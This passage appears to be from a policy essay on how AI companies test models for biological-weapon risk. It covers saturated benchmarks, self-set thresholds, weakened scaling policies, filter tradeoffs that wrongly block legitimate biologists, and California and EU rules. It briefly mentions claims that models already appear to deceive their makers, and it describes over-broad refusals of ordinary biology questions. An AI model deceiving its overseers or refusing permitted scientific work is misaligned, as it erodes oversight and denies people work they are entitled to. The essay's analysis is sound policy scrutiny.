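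Tests also stop distinguishing dangerous models from merely knowledgeable ones once every new model scores near the top. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May 2026, and urged the company to develop new tests with outsiders and run larger trials with people.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's new tests, in which the model predicts the results of experiments that seven academics have not yet published, so it cannot have memorised the answers. But the test covers only 21 results. If a model predicted 15 of them correctly, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 89 percent. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, and it would be a weak basis for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

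### Companies as their own judges

The company that wants to release a model also sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. Outside testers can partly correct for this conflict of interest. SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and found that one version, with its external filters turned off, rarely refused a type of request it should have refused. OpenAI supplied a corrected version before the launch, and versions with the full safeguards had refused such requests throughout. This is good evidence that outsiders can find faults in time, but the fault was in a safeguard that both the company and the testers wanted to work. It is harder for testers to tell a company that its model has crossed a threshold and that the release must wait.

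Companies can also rewrite their rules. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed some evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it amended the security standard so that it no longer covered threats from company insiders with sophisticated skills. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

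An if-then commitment loses much of its value if the company can change the condition as a model gets close to meeting it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes holding companies to the commitments that people would have written in 2020, such as pausing once AI appears to deceive its makers, and argues that models have already met those conditions or come close.

One reasonable reply is that people who wrote thresholds years ago knew little about what the models would be like. Experts, for instance, seem to have read too much into the virology test that o3 passed. Keeping a bad threshold only because it came first would be a mistake. But a company should explain a change by citing something it has learned, preferably before it knows whether its next model would pass. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's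 directors, has also been able to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers.

### The cost to biologists

Most people who ask detailed questions about viruses are students, doctors or scientists. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model.

Wrongful blocks are hard to avoid when dangerous users are rare. Suppose a filter checks a million biology questions a day, and ten come from people planning harm. If it blocks 95 percent of the dangerous questions and 5 percent of the others, it stops nine or ten dangerous questions and about 50,000 innocent ones. A looser filter with 85 percent fewer wrongful blocks would let through another 42,500 innocent questions a day. If it caught only 90 percent of the dangerous questions, it would miss one more of them every two days.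 Choosing between the filters requires an estimate of how often a dangerous question leads to an attack, though the capability threshold was supposed to make such an estimate unnecessary.

Companies can improve the tradeoff between preventing misuse and allowing legitimate use by checking who their users are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical organisations to apply for the less restricted Mythos, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes "trust-based access" to a life sciences model. Such checks help established laboratories more than students or small clinics, and they offer little protection against a trained insider like the scientist whom the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters.

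### What California and the European Union ask for

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a biological weapon. The anthrax letters, which made 22 people ill, would not have reached the casualty threshold.

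"Foreseeable and material" excludes risks that are merely conceivable, but the law sets no minimum probability. Developers must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, so the law largely adopts the companies' own approach. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, which makes uplift part of the definition. A developer can still weaken its promises, but if it changes its framework significantly, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million.

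The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is close to Kaplan and Garrick's definition. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists biological attacks among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. This includes the risk that a model significantly lowers the barriers to such attacks for malicious people. Companies that sign the code agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of each risk.

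The European code asks companies to estimate a probability but accepts qualitative estimates, so a company can write "unlikely" beside "severe" and comply. It also tells companies to define their risk levels at least partly by what a model can do. California's rules do not ask for a probability. A company can therefore satisfy both sets of rules without publishing a figure that anyone could later compare with events.
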